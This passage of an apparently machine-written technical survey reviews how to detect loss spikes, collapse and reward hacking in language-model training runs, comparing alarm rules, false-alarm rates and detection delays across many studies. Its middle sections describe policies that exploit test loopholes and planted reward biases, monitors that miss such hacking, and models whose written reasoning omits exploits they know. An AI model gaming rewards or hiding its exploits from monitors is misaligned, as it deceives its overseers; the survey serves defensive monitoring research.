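| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
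| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

With independent normal noise, a cutoff of 5 would produce about 0.3 false spikes in 1.1 million steps. Nearly all of the observed spikes are therefore real departures from the local baseline, but most didn't lead the team to roll back the run. An engineer who stopped the 3.7B run at every spike would have stopped it 226 times, whereas the team rolled it back once.

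About three-quarters of the spikes remained in the final runs. We can't call all of these false alarms, because nobody measured how the models would have turned out without them. *K2-V2* reports that wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tests. Many of the others were very short. In the first phase of the 375B run, half of those that remained lasted four steps or fewer.

When spikes occur also seems to depend on the recipe. In *K2-V2*, where the learning rate declined during training, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. For the *K2-Horizon* models that kept a constant learning rate, between 43% and 67% of spikes came in that first 40%, compared with 91% for the 0.9B model, whose rate declined. The K2 Team suspects that the constant rate caused the later spikes. If so, a Bayesian detector whose hazard rate was based on one recipe could be badly calibrated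 for the other.

### The live monitor and its restarts

The team's live monitor used a simpler rule that ignores brief spikes. For *K2-Horizon*, a program checked the latest 35 minutes of losses every half hour and restarted the run if ten consecutive losses were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. A more sensitive version, with five losses and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only sent a message.

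These thresholds depend on the normal level of the loss. The 375B model's loss averaged 0.88 near the end of the first phase. The team then changed the training data, and the loss was still 1.01 after 50,000 steps of the second phase. With unchanged thresholds, the message rule would have fired almost continuously on healthy training. The team acknowledges that such thresholds need retuning when the loss range shifts.

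The 375B log also contains rare evidence of how well restarts work. When the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18 around step 199,555, the team restarted training from step 199,500. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within the next four steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got past this point without a spike, but so did four later attempts from step 199,500. More spikes followed, and near step 200,520 the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to an earlier one got it past the problem.

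An alarm just before the first spike might therefore have been little help if the engineer had returned only to the latest checkpoint. These repeated attempts also make the spikes on discarded branches hard to interpret, since several can come from one underlying problem.

The gradient norm gave little warning. Each standard deviation of increase in its logarithm over the previous ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Increases between 11 and 100 steps earlier had no measurable additional effect, and the K2 Team thinks the rise in the last ten steps may be part of the spike itself.

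Even if the rise is a real warning, spikes are too rare for it to be a good alarm. The first phase had about one spike per 800 steps. An increase of two standard deviations would raise the chance of a spike at the next step to about one in 220, so nearly all such alarms would be false.

### Comparing the false-alarm rates

The studies define failure differently, and their monitors check the log at different intervals.

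| | Zhao and colleagues | Karlov and Kravatskiy | *K2-Horizon* and *K2-V2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of training | Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Supervised training of small transformers | Pretraining |
| What counts as a failure | KL explosion, reward collapse, lasting loss jump or non-finite value | More than a tenfold rise in loss, or a non-finite value | Loss more than five robust standard deviations above its rolling median |
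| How often the monitor checks | Up to four times per run | Every 50 updates | Every step in the retrospective count |
| How the study counts false alarms | Per healthy run | Per 10,000 updates | No false-alarm count |

In one *K2-Horizon* example, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. This is a spike under the K2 Team's rule but would not be a failure in either of the other studies. The jump from 0.9 to 18 would be a spike for Karlov and Kravatskiy too, but Zhao and colleagues would class it as a failure only if the loss never recovered.

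We also need to convert the false-alarm rates to a common unit before comparing them. One false alarm per five healthy 500-step runs corresponds to an average run length of about 2,240 steps, and 2.66 per 10,000 updates corresponds to about 3,760. At the second rate, about 12% of healthy 500-step runs would have a false alarm, but a pretraining run of 1.1 million steps would have nearly 300 false alarms.

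The usefulness of the gradient norm varied just as much between studies. It predicted 22 of 23 spikes in the small transformers, while a gradient-norm rule caught 30% of the failures in the mixed collection of runs. In the 375B pretraining run, it gave no measurable warning more than ten steps ahead. The low loss and smooth curve before the small transformers' spikes suggest a gradual build-up, which the 375B model's gradient norm didn't show. A team that monitors gradient norms during reinforcement learning would therefore need to test them on its own failures.

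## Reward hacking and collapse in reinforcement-learning runs

No published study or recent preprint seems to have run CUSUM, Bayesian online detection or a drift test on the reward, policy KL or entropy curves of a language model in reinforcement learning and reported both detection delay and false alarms. Two preprints come close. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva ran a drift test on the reward curves of small networks, and Xu and colleagues ran CUSUM on a language model's entropy within single answers, after training. The evidence on reward hacking and collapse is therefore indirect. It shows which measurements change in a failing run and roughly when, but rarely how soon a calibrated detector would respond.

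### An alarm rule tested on new collapses

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Wang used GRPO to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. A policy normally earned a reward only by finishing the task. Wang added a small reward for correctly predicting what the game would show next. Eleven runs that kept both this extra reward and GRPO's usual advantage formula collapsed.

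Dividing by the group's standard deviation caused the collapse. When every attempt at a task fails, the attempts differ in little besides the extra reward. If those rewards differ by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the standard deviation is also ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same size. The policy learned to favor predictable situations, which made it fail more tasks and produced more groups in which only prediction mattered. Collapsed policies on ALFWorld predicted perfectly, used all 50 moves and completed no tasks. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate ended at 52%, about the same as without the extra reward.

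Wang's alarm rule combines three curves and fires when entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 0.95 and episodes last at least 95% of the permitted length. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, froze them, and applied the rule once to 14 other runs. In the three that collapsed, it fired 73, 53 and 13 steps before the success rate fell to almost zero for good. It also fired in one of the 11 that didn't collapse, but that run later scored slightly below the baseline, so the alarm may not have been entirely wrong.

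These are good results from a small sample. At 95% confidence, three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and one false alarm in 11 runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 36%. The runs lasted 150 steps, so the rule raised about one false alarm per 1,650 steps. At that rate, about a quarter of healthy 500-step runs would have a false alarm. Five more collapses occurred after the test date, but Wang never scored the rule on them.

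Entropy alone would have done much worse. It dipped to 0.095 in a run that was doing well and to 0.094 in another that didn't collapse. In a third run it reached 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. All three values are below Verma's recommended threshold of 0.10, although the rule requires about ten steps below it. After a collapse, entropy rose to between 0.39 and 0.52, so an engineer who looked only at its current level might have thought the run had recovered.

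The lead times are also measured back from a late event, the collapse itself. In the original run of the four-billion-parameter model, success began its final decline at about step 45 and reached zero at step 85. Nothing Wang tried after such a decline rescued a policy, including phasing out the extra reward and removing the division. An alarm 13 steps before the collapse might therefore come too late to rescue the policy, though it could still save some compute.

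The rule is also specific to this failure. Most training runs don't log prediction accuracy, because the policy has no prediction task. In two further runs, Wang used the prediction task as an extra loss instead of a reward, and the eight-billion-parameter model collapsed in a different way. Wang measured answer length in one of these runs, and it fell from 179 tokens per move to 36. The rule doesn't cover this kind of collapse, because episodes didn't lengthen to the limit.

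### Hacking that leaves no trace in the log

Reward hacking is harder to detect than collapse because a hacking run can have exactly the same curves as a successful one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of answer, A and B. In one case both are correct, and in the other B is a hack. The policy starts from the same weights and gets the same rewards in both cases, so the first update is identical, and so are all later answers and updates. A monitor that uses only the training record must therefore make the same decision in both cases, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the hacking in the second.

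Even when training is random, the records have the same distribution in both worlds, so the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not the policy is hacking. Its detection rate for this pair of worlds therefore equals its false-alarm rate.

The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible loophole, but a monitor can still detect the use of a particular one. For example, a hack might make answers shorter or more repetitive. A team could notice the change if it knew what honest answers look like, but it would have to learn that from something outside the training record.

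*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing service that runs many fine-tuning jobs. In the simulation, 60% of the jobs using reinforcement learning from human feedback end in reward hacking. One stopping rule stopped a job when its training loss plateaued, and another stopped it after two consecutive declines in a held-out score.

| Stopping rule | Hacking runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
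|---|---|---|
| Plateau in training loss | 38% | 25% |
| Two declines in held-out score | 99% | 1.5% |

The simulation favored the held-out score in this comparison because the score keeps improving until the end of healthy runs, apart from noise, while the loss levels off at a similar point in healthy and hacking runs. In real runs, the held-out score often levels off too. If a run's true score stays flat and each measurement has independent noise, six evaluations will include two consecutive declines about 52% of the time. Zhang and colleagues mention CUSUM and Bayesian change-point detection as alternatives but prefer a rule that operators can easily understand. CUSUM would at least account for the size of each decline.

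The two-decline rule is also slow. In a 500-step run evaluated after every 15% of training, evaluations are 75 steps apart, so the second decline comes at least 75 steps after the score peaks. The rule saved 10% of the planned compute at this interval, 24% with evaluations every 5% of training, and less than 1% with evaluations every 30%. Most of the delay comes from waiting for data, and changing the detector cannot shorten that wait.

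### When does hacking begin?

To measure a detection delay, researchers also need to know when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment built for this purpose. One language model scores each answer against a list of criteria, and a second checks it for one planted feature, such as self-praise, which adds a bonus of 0.5. The researchers can see both parts of the reward, but the policy, a four-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, receives only the total.

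The experiments tested four planted biases on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Hacking emerged in six of the eight runs, where the total reward kept climbing while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. After training, a model that had learned self-praise scored 24% on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33% for one trained without the bonus.

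The onset rule requires the average gap between the total and the first judge's score to be at or above one threshold while the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature is at or above another. Wang and colleagues smoothed both curves and applied the rule with 12 pairs of thresholds. They took the most common result as the reference onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

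They then tested whether a language model could find the onset without seeing the separate scores. The table shows the steps chosen by their best agent, which can search the log and run calculations on it. The last column is for a simpler monitor that reads the model's reasoning one step at a time and also sees the reward.

| Dataset and planted bias | Reference onset | Range | Best agent | Fixed monitor |
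|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | missed |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 190 |
| VerInstruct, answer format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 263 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 290 |

The onset range is 4 steps wide in one run but 142 in another. The wider range comes from the format bias, which spread slowly because the required layout was hard for the policy to produce. Its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. In that run, an alarm at step 383 would come 82 steps after the reference onset but 60 steps before the onset given by the strictest pair of thresholds.

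The best agent's errors total 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them from the format run. If any estimate within the range counts as correct, the total falls to 11 steps. The fixed monitor missed three runs. A version without access to the reward curve missed the same three and had smaller errors on the others, so that access didn't help.

These errors don't measure detection delay, because the agent had the whole log. It could compare the beginning with the end, form a theory about the shortcut and then search backwards for its first appearance. An online monitor at step 482 would have only the first few answers to go on. To measure delay, the researchers would have to replay the log and record when the agent first raised an alarm. The comparison also covers only runs with hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

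Even so, the agent's success shows that the answers contain information that the reward curve lacks. Suppose the share of answers with the planted feature rises by 40 percentage points over 100 steps. The bonus then raises the mean reward by 0.2, or 0.002 per step, which looks like ordinary learning. The change is easy to see in the text, because answers that used to end normally now end with self-praise.

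In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models to solve programming problems whose tests had a loophole, and recorded 325 runs under 33 recipes. They define onset differently, as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

The onset of reward hacking varied considerably even when the researchers repeated the same recipe. Predicting the median onset of five runs from the median of five others gave an average error of 24%, which would be about 47 steps for a median onset at step 200. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, had an error of only 11%. It tracks the probability that each problem leads to a correct answer, a hack or something else, and learns how each batch of answers changes these probabilities.

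The simulator predicts hacking before training starts, so it can't detect hacking in a run under way. But its output could supply the hazard for a Bayesian detector. If 100 simulated runs all reach step 100 without hacking and five start hacking over the next ten steps, the hazard in that stretch is about 0.005 per step. Onset is defined here as the point where half the answers are hacks, so a detector would need a higher hazard earlier on.

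The model's initial behaviour is a poor guide to when hacking will begin. Deng and colleagues found that a policy with more hacks before training could take longer to reach the halfway mark. Hacking began earlier with more answers per problem, and also when the problems were ordered from easy to hard. In CHERRL, a bias emerged sooner if it tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in bad answers than in good ones, and it emerged after step 450 on both datasets. A hazard rate estimated from one training recipe or loophole could therefore be badly wrong for another.

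### Asking the model about its own shortcuts

Some signals may change before hacking becomes common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for such a signal by questioning the policy during training. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. They used a complete set of tests, held out from training, to determine which programs worked.

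At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model the same set of hacked programs. They asked whether each program was correct, whether it would pass the training tests, and what would make it pass. Two other language models gave the replies separate ratings from 0 to 5 for judging correctness, predicting the test result and explaining the exploit. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three ratings are at least 4.

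Averaged over runs, the PRIME score crossed 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of answers at two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164, about 40 steps later. But Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe the curves and did not calibrate it as an alarm. Averaging also removes much of the noise that a monitor would face in a single run.

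The lead here also depends on the choice of reference event. The hack rate was still about 40% near step 180, so the halfway rule from *SimHack* would put the onset after step 180 and lengthen the lead to more than 56 steps. But the share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked near step 100, about 24 steps before the PRIME score crossed its threshold. A team with such tests might have noticed the problem just as early by tracking that share.

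Stronger evidence comes from 200 checkpoints saved before the onset. Among those where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37% if the PRIME score was high and 5% if it was low. The score therefore helps predict later hacking even when the current hack rate is low.

The PRIME score measures what the model has learned about the loopholes, even if the model has stopped exploiting them. When the researchers switched a hacking run to the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. An alarm based on the score would have kept sounding after the tests were fixed. The warning would still have been of some use, because hacking returned within 22 steps after the researchers restored the flawed tests.

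Reading the model's reasoning is easier than questioning it, but reveals less. About a third of the understanding of exploits that the model showed when questioned was missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. This may partly explain why the fixed monitors did poorly in CHERRL, although planted preferences for style are a different kind of hack.

### Outliers among the answers

A reward model can also supply a measurement of the text. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained one called InfoRM that compresses each answer into a list of numbers. The training encourages these numbers to keep what predicts human preference and discard the rest. The researchers record the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for answers from the model before reinforcement learning. They then measure how far each new answer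 s lies from that baseline:

D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures deviations relative to the usual spread in each direction. If the baseline numbers are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each answer. The proposed statistic is the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01, which by construction is about 1% before training.

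Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers were much farther from the baseline than ordinary ones, which stayed close to it even after reinforcement learning. This held for four models and 15 datasets. They propose using the share of outliers to decide when to stop a run early.

Suppose hacking raises the share of outliers from 1% to 5%. The information divergence is then 0.041 nats per answer, or about 10.6 nats for a batch of 256 independent answers. An average run length of 10,000 steps between false alarms requires about 9.2 nats, so a CUSUM on the number of outliers could in principle raise an alarm after one or two steps.

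The calculation assumes that the healthy share stays at 1% throughout training. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because a policy that learns a better style of answer also moves away from its starting point. The researchers' labels don't settle whether such a move is hacking, because they come from GPT-4, which looked for common patterns of hacking. Both GPT-4 and the reward model could miss a new kind of hack. The method also requires InfoRM, since the researchers saw no such outliers in a standard reward model.

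*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) represents each answer by the gradient it produces and sorts the answers into clusters. On a set of mathematics problems, this method identified hacked answers from the earliest checkpoints, well before hacking became dominant at step 20. Detection became less accurate once more than 90% of answers were hacks, because the clustering favours groups of similar size. Hacking that is missed early could therefore be harder to detect later, even though it is more common by then.

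### Tails behind steady averages

Collapse can also start in a small part of the data. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this in models that call external tools, such as a search engine. For each token, the engineers computed the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. They tracked the 95th percentile of its absolute value separately for tokens generated before and after a tool call.

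This percentile grew steadily during training in text that followed tool calls, but stayed stable or fell in ordinary text. Average loss, reward and entropy did not spike over the same period. The proposed explanation is that tool results put the policy in situations to which the reference model assigns low probability, where small changes to the policy can produce very large ratios. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports this explanation.

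An average can hide such a change. Suppose tokens after tool calls make up 10% of the total, and the largest 6% of their log-ratios rise in magnitude from 0.5 to 1.5. The 95th percentile for tokens after tool calls triples, but the average magnitude over all tokens rises by only 0.006, because the change affects six tokens in every thousand.

Microsoft's experiments show that a tail can grow while the averages stay steady, but not how often a collapse follows. The experiments were small and short, and the post gives no alarm threshold, detection delay or false-alarm rate. A percentile that grows in every healthy run would need the same drift corrections as entropy or policy KL.

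Many training systems use one program to write the answers and another to calculate the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch can give a similar early sign. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports a run with deliberately distorted token weights in which the mismatch rose noticeably while entropy and the gradient norm still looked normal. All three were abnormal once training collapsed. This ordering comes from inspecting plots, so a well-calibrated CUSUM on entropy might have detected a change sooner and reduced the mismatch's lead.

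*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports a training run in which a coding agent's reward fell from 0.35 to 0.05 over 29 steps. The agreement between the two programs fell below 0.95 at step 21, eight steps before the engineers stopped the run. The same analysis places the collapse more than ten steps before step 17, so the threshold crossing came at least 14 steps after the collapse, too late to be an early warning.

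*LEGO-RL* separates trends from noise by fitting a straight line to each curve and dividing the slope by its standard error. This ratio was −7.5 for reward and −3.3 for agreement. For the gradient norm it was within ±2, which counted as noise. The ratios use the whole run, including the steps after the collapse, and ordinary standard errors ignore the correlation between neighbouring steps.

### Spread within groups

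Verma recommends watching the standard deviation of reward as well as its mean, because a group of attempts at the same problem provides no training signal if every attempt gets the same reward. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has the same mean reward as one that solves every problem half the time, but the first policy's groups have no spread in reward.

This signal appears in several of the failures. In the last three steps of the *LEGO-RL* run, two batches contained no partly solved groups. In Wang's original collapse, the share of groups in which every attempt failed rose from about 65% to over 90%, whereas in healthy runs it fell to about 25%. In two later runs, the share reached 100% and stayed there, just as the success rate on validation tasks reached zero. A share that stays at 100% only confirms a collapse, so any warning would have to come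 from the earlier rise.

Verma also suggests logging the share of outputs that the software can't parse, since a rise can mean that the policy is drifting away from the required format. Used alone, however, this check can rate a collapsed policy as healthier than a working one. When Wang replayed a collapsed policy, it repeated its previous action 93% of the time, but only 0.5% of its moves were invalid, compared with 17% for a healthy policy of the same size.

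### Runs that aren't learning

A training log can also look calm because the policy has barely changed. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov et al., 2026) applied reinforcement learning to looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. Two runs with the same learning rate had very different results.

| | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH) |
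|---|---|---|
| Answers correct at the start of training | 30% | 77% |
| Policy KL, first 20 steps | 0.013 | below 0.001 |
| Policy KL, last 20 steps | 0.084 | 0.003 |
| Gradient norm, last 20 steps | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Change in test score | +12 points | −0.5 points |

The harder problems had the higher success rate because the two runs started from different checkpoints. With 77% of answers correct, many groups had little or no variation in reward, so the policy hardly moved. In four other runs, the learning rate was ten times lower and policy KL was still near 0.0002 after as many as 421 steps.

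An alarm triggered only by high policy KL would miss all five stalled runs. A minimum KL threshold would catch them, and the difference from the successful run was already visible in the first 20 steps. However, one successful run is not enough to determine where to set that threshold. The stalled runs also have no change point to detect, because their policies never started learning properly.

A further run from Marchenko and colleagues did collapse. Their models learn how likely they are to stop after each pass through the layers. The probability of using the last pass, which can be plotted as a separate training curve, fell from 0.29 to 0.22 by step 40 and to 0.05 by step 95. Mean reward was still 0.69 between steps 61 and 80, then fell to 0.23 over the last 20 steps. By step 120, the answers had grown so long that three-quarters of them hit the length limit.

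In a second run, which blocked the updates that caused the shift, the probability stayed between 0.28 and 0.31. A frozen baseline from that run would have revealed the first run's fall by step 40, while the first run's reward still looked good. The comparison is imperfect because the runs also differed in batch size, learning-rate schedule and other settings. Ordinary language models don't have this probability to track, but the case suggests monitoring any part of a model that training could switch off.

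### Fixed checks on entropy and lost answers

Some methods check for collapse at a fixed step instead of monitoring the whole run. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* compares entropy at steps 10 and 150 of a GRPO run and flags the run if entropy has fallen by more than half. The model with the most supervised training had lost 64% of its entropy by step 150. Stopping a 400-step run at that step saves 62.5% of its compute. However, a collapse between steps 20 and 50 would be over long before the check.

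The paper also screens models before any reinforcement learning, flagging those whose entropy is below 0.18 nats. Across 15 measurements, lower starting entropy correlated with worse peak results after GRPO (rank correlation 0.69). The screen can help a team decide which run to watch closely, but like *SimHack*, it estimates a run's risk and can't detect a change in the run's behaviour.

A probe on fixed text could detect a narrowing policy sooner than the usual policy KL, which averages over answers sampled from the current policy and so gives little weight to answers the policy now rarely generates. The forward KL averages over answers from the reference model instead. An engineer can save a set of those answers once, with the reference model's probabilities, and score them with the policy every few steps without generating new text.

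Suppose the reference model gives two answers to a question equally often and training makes the policy favour one of them.

| Probability of the favoured answer | Usual policy KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.99% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

In this example, the usual KL cannot exceed 0.69, however small the policy's probability for the other answer becomes. The forward KL keeps growing as that probability falls, so a detector has a larger change to detect.

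It also grows when the policy correctly abandons wrong answers. Saving only answers that pass an independent check removes this source of false alarms, because an improving policy is less likely to make correct answers improbable. The policy may still settle on one correct method and drop the rest, so the team would have to decide whether that loss of variety should trigger an alarm.
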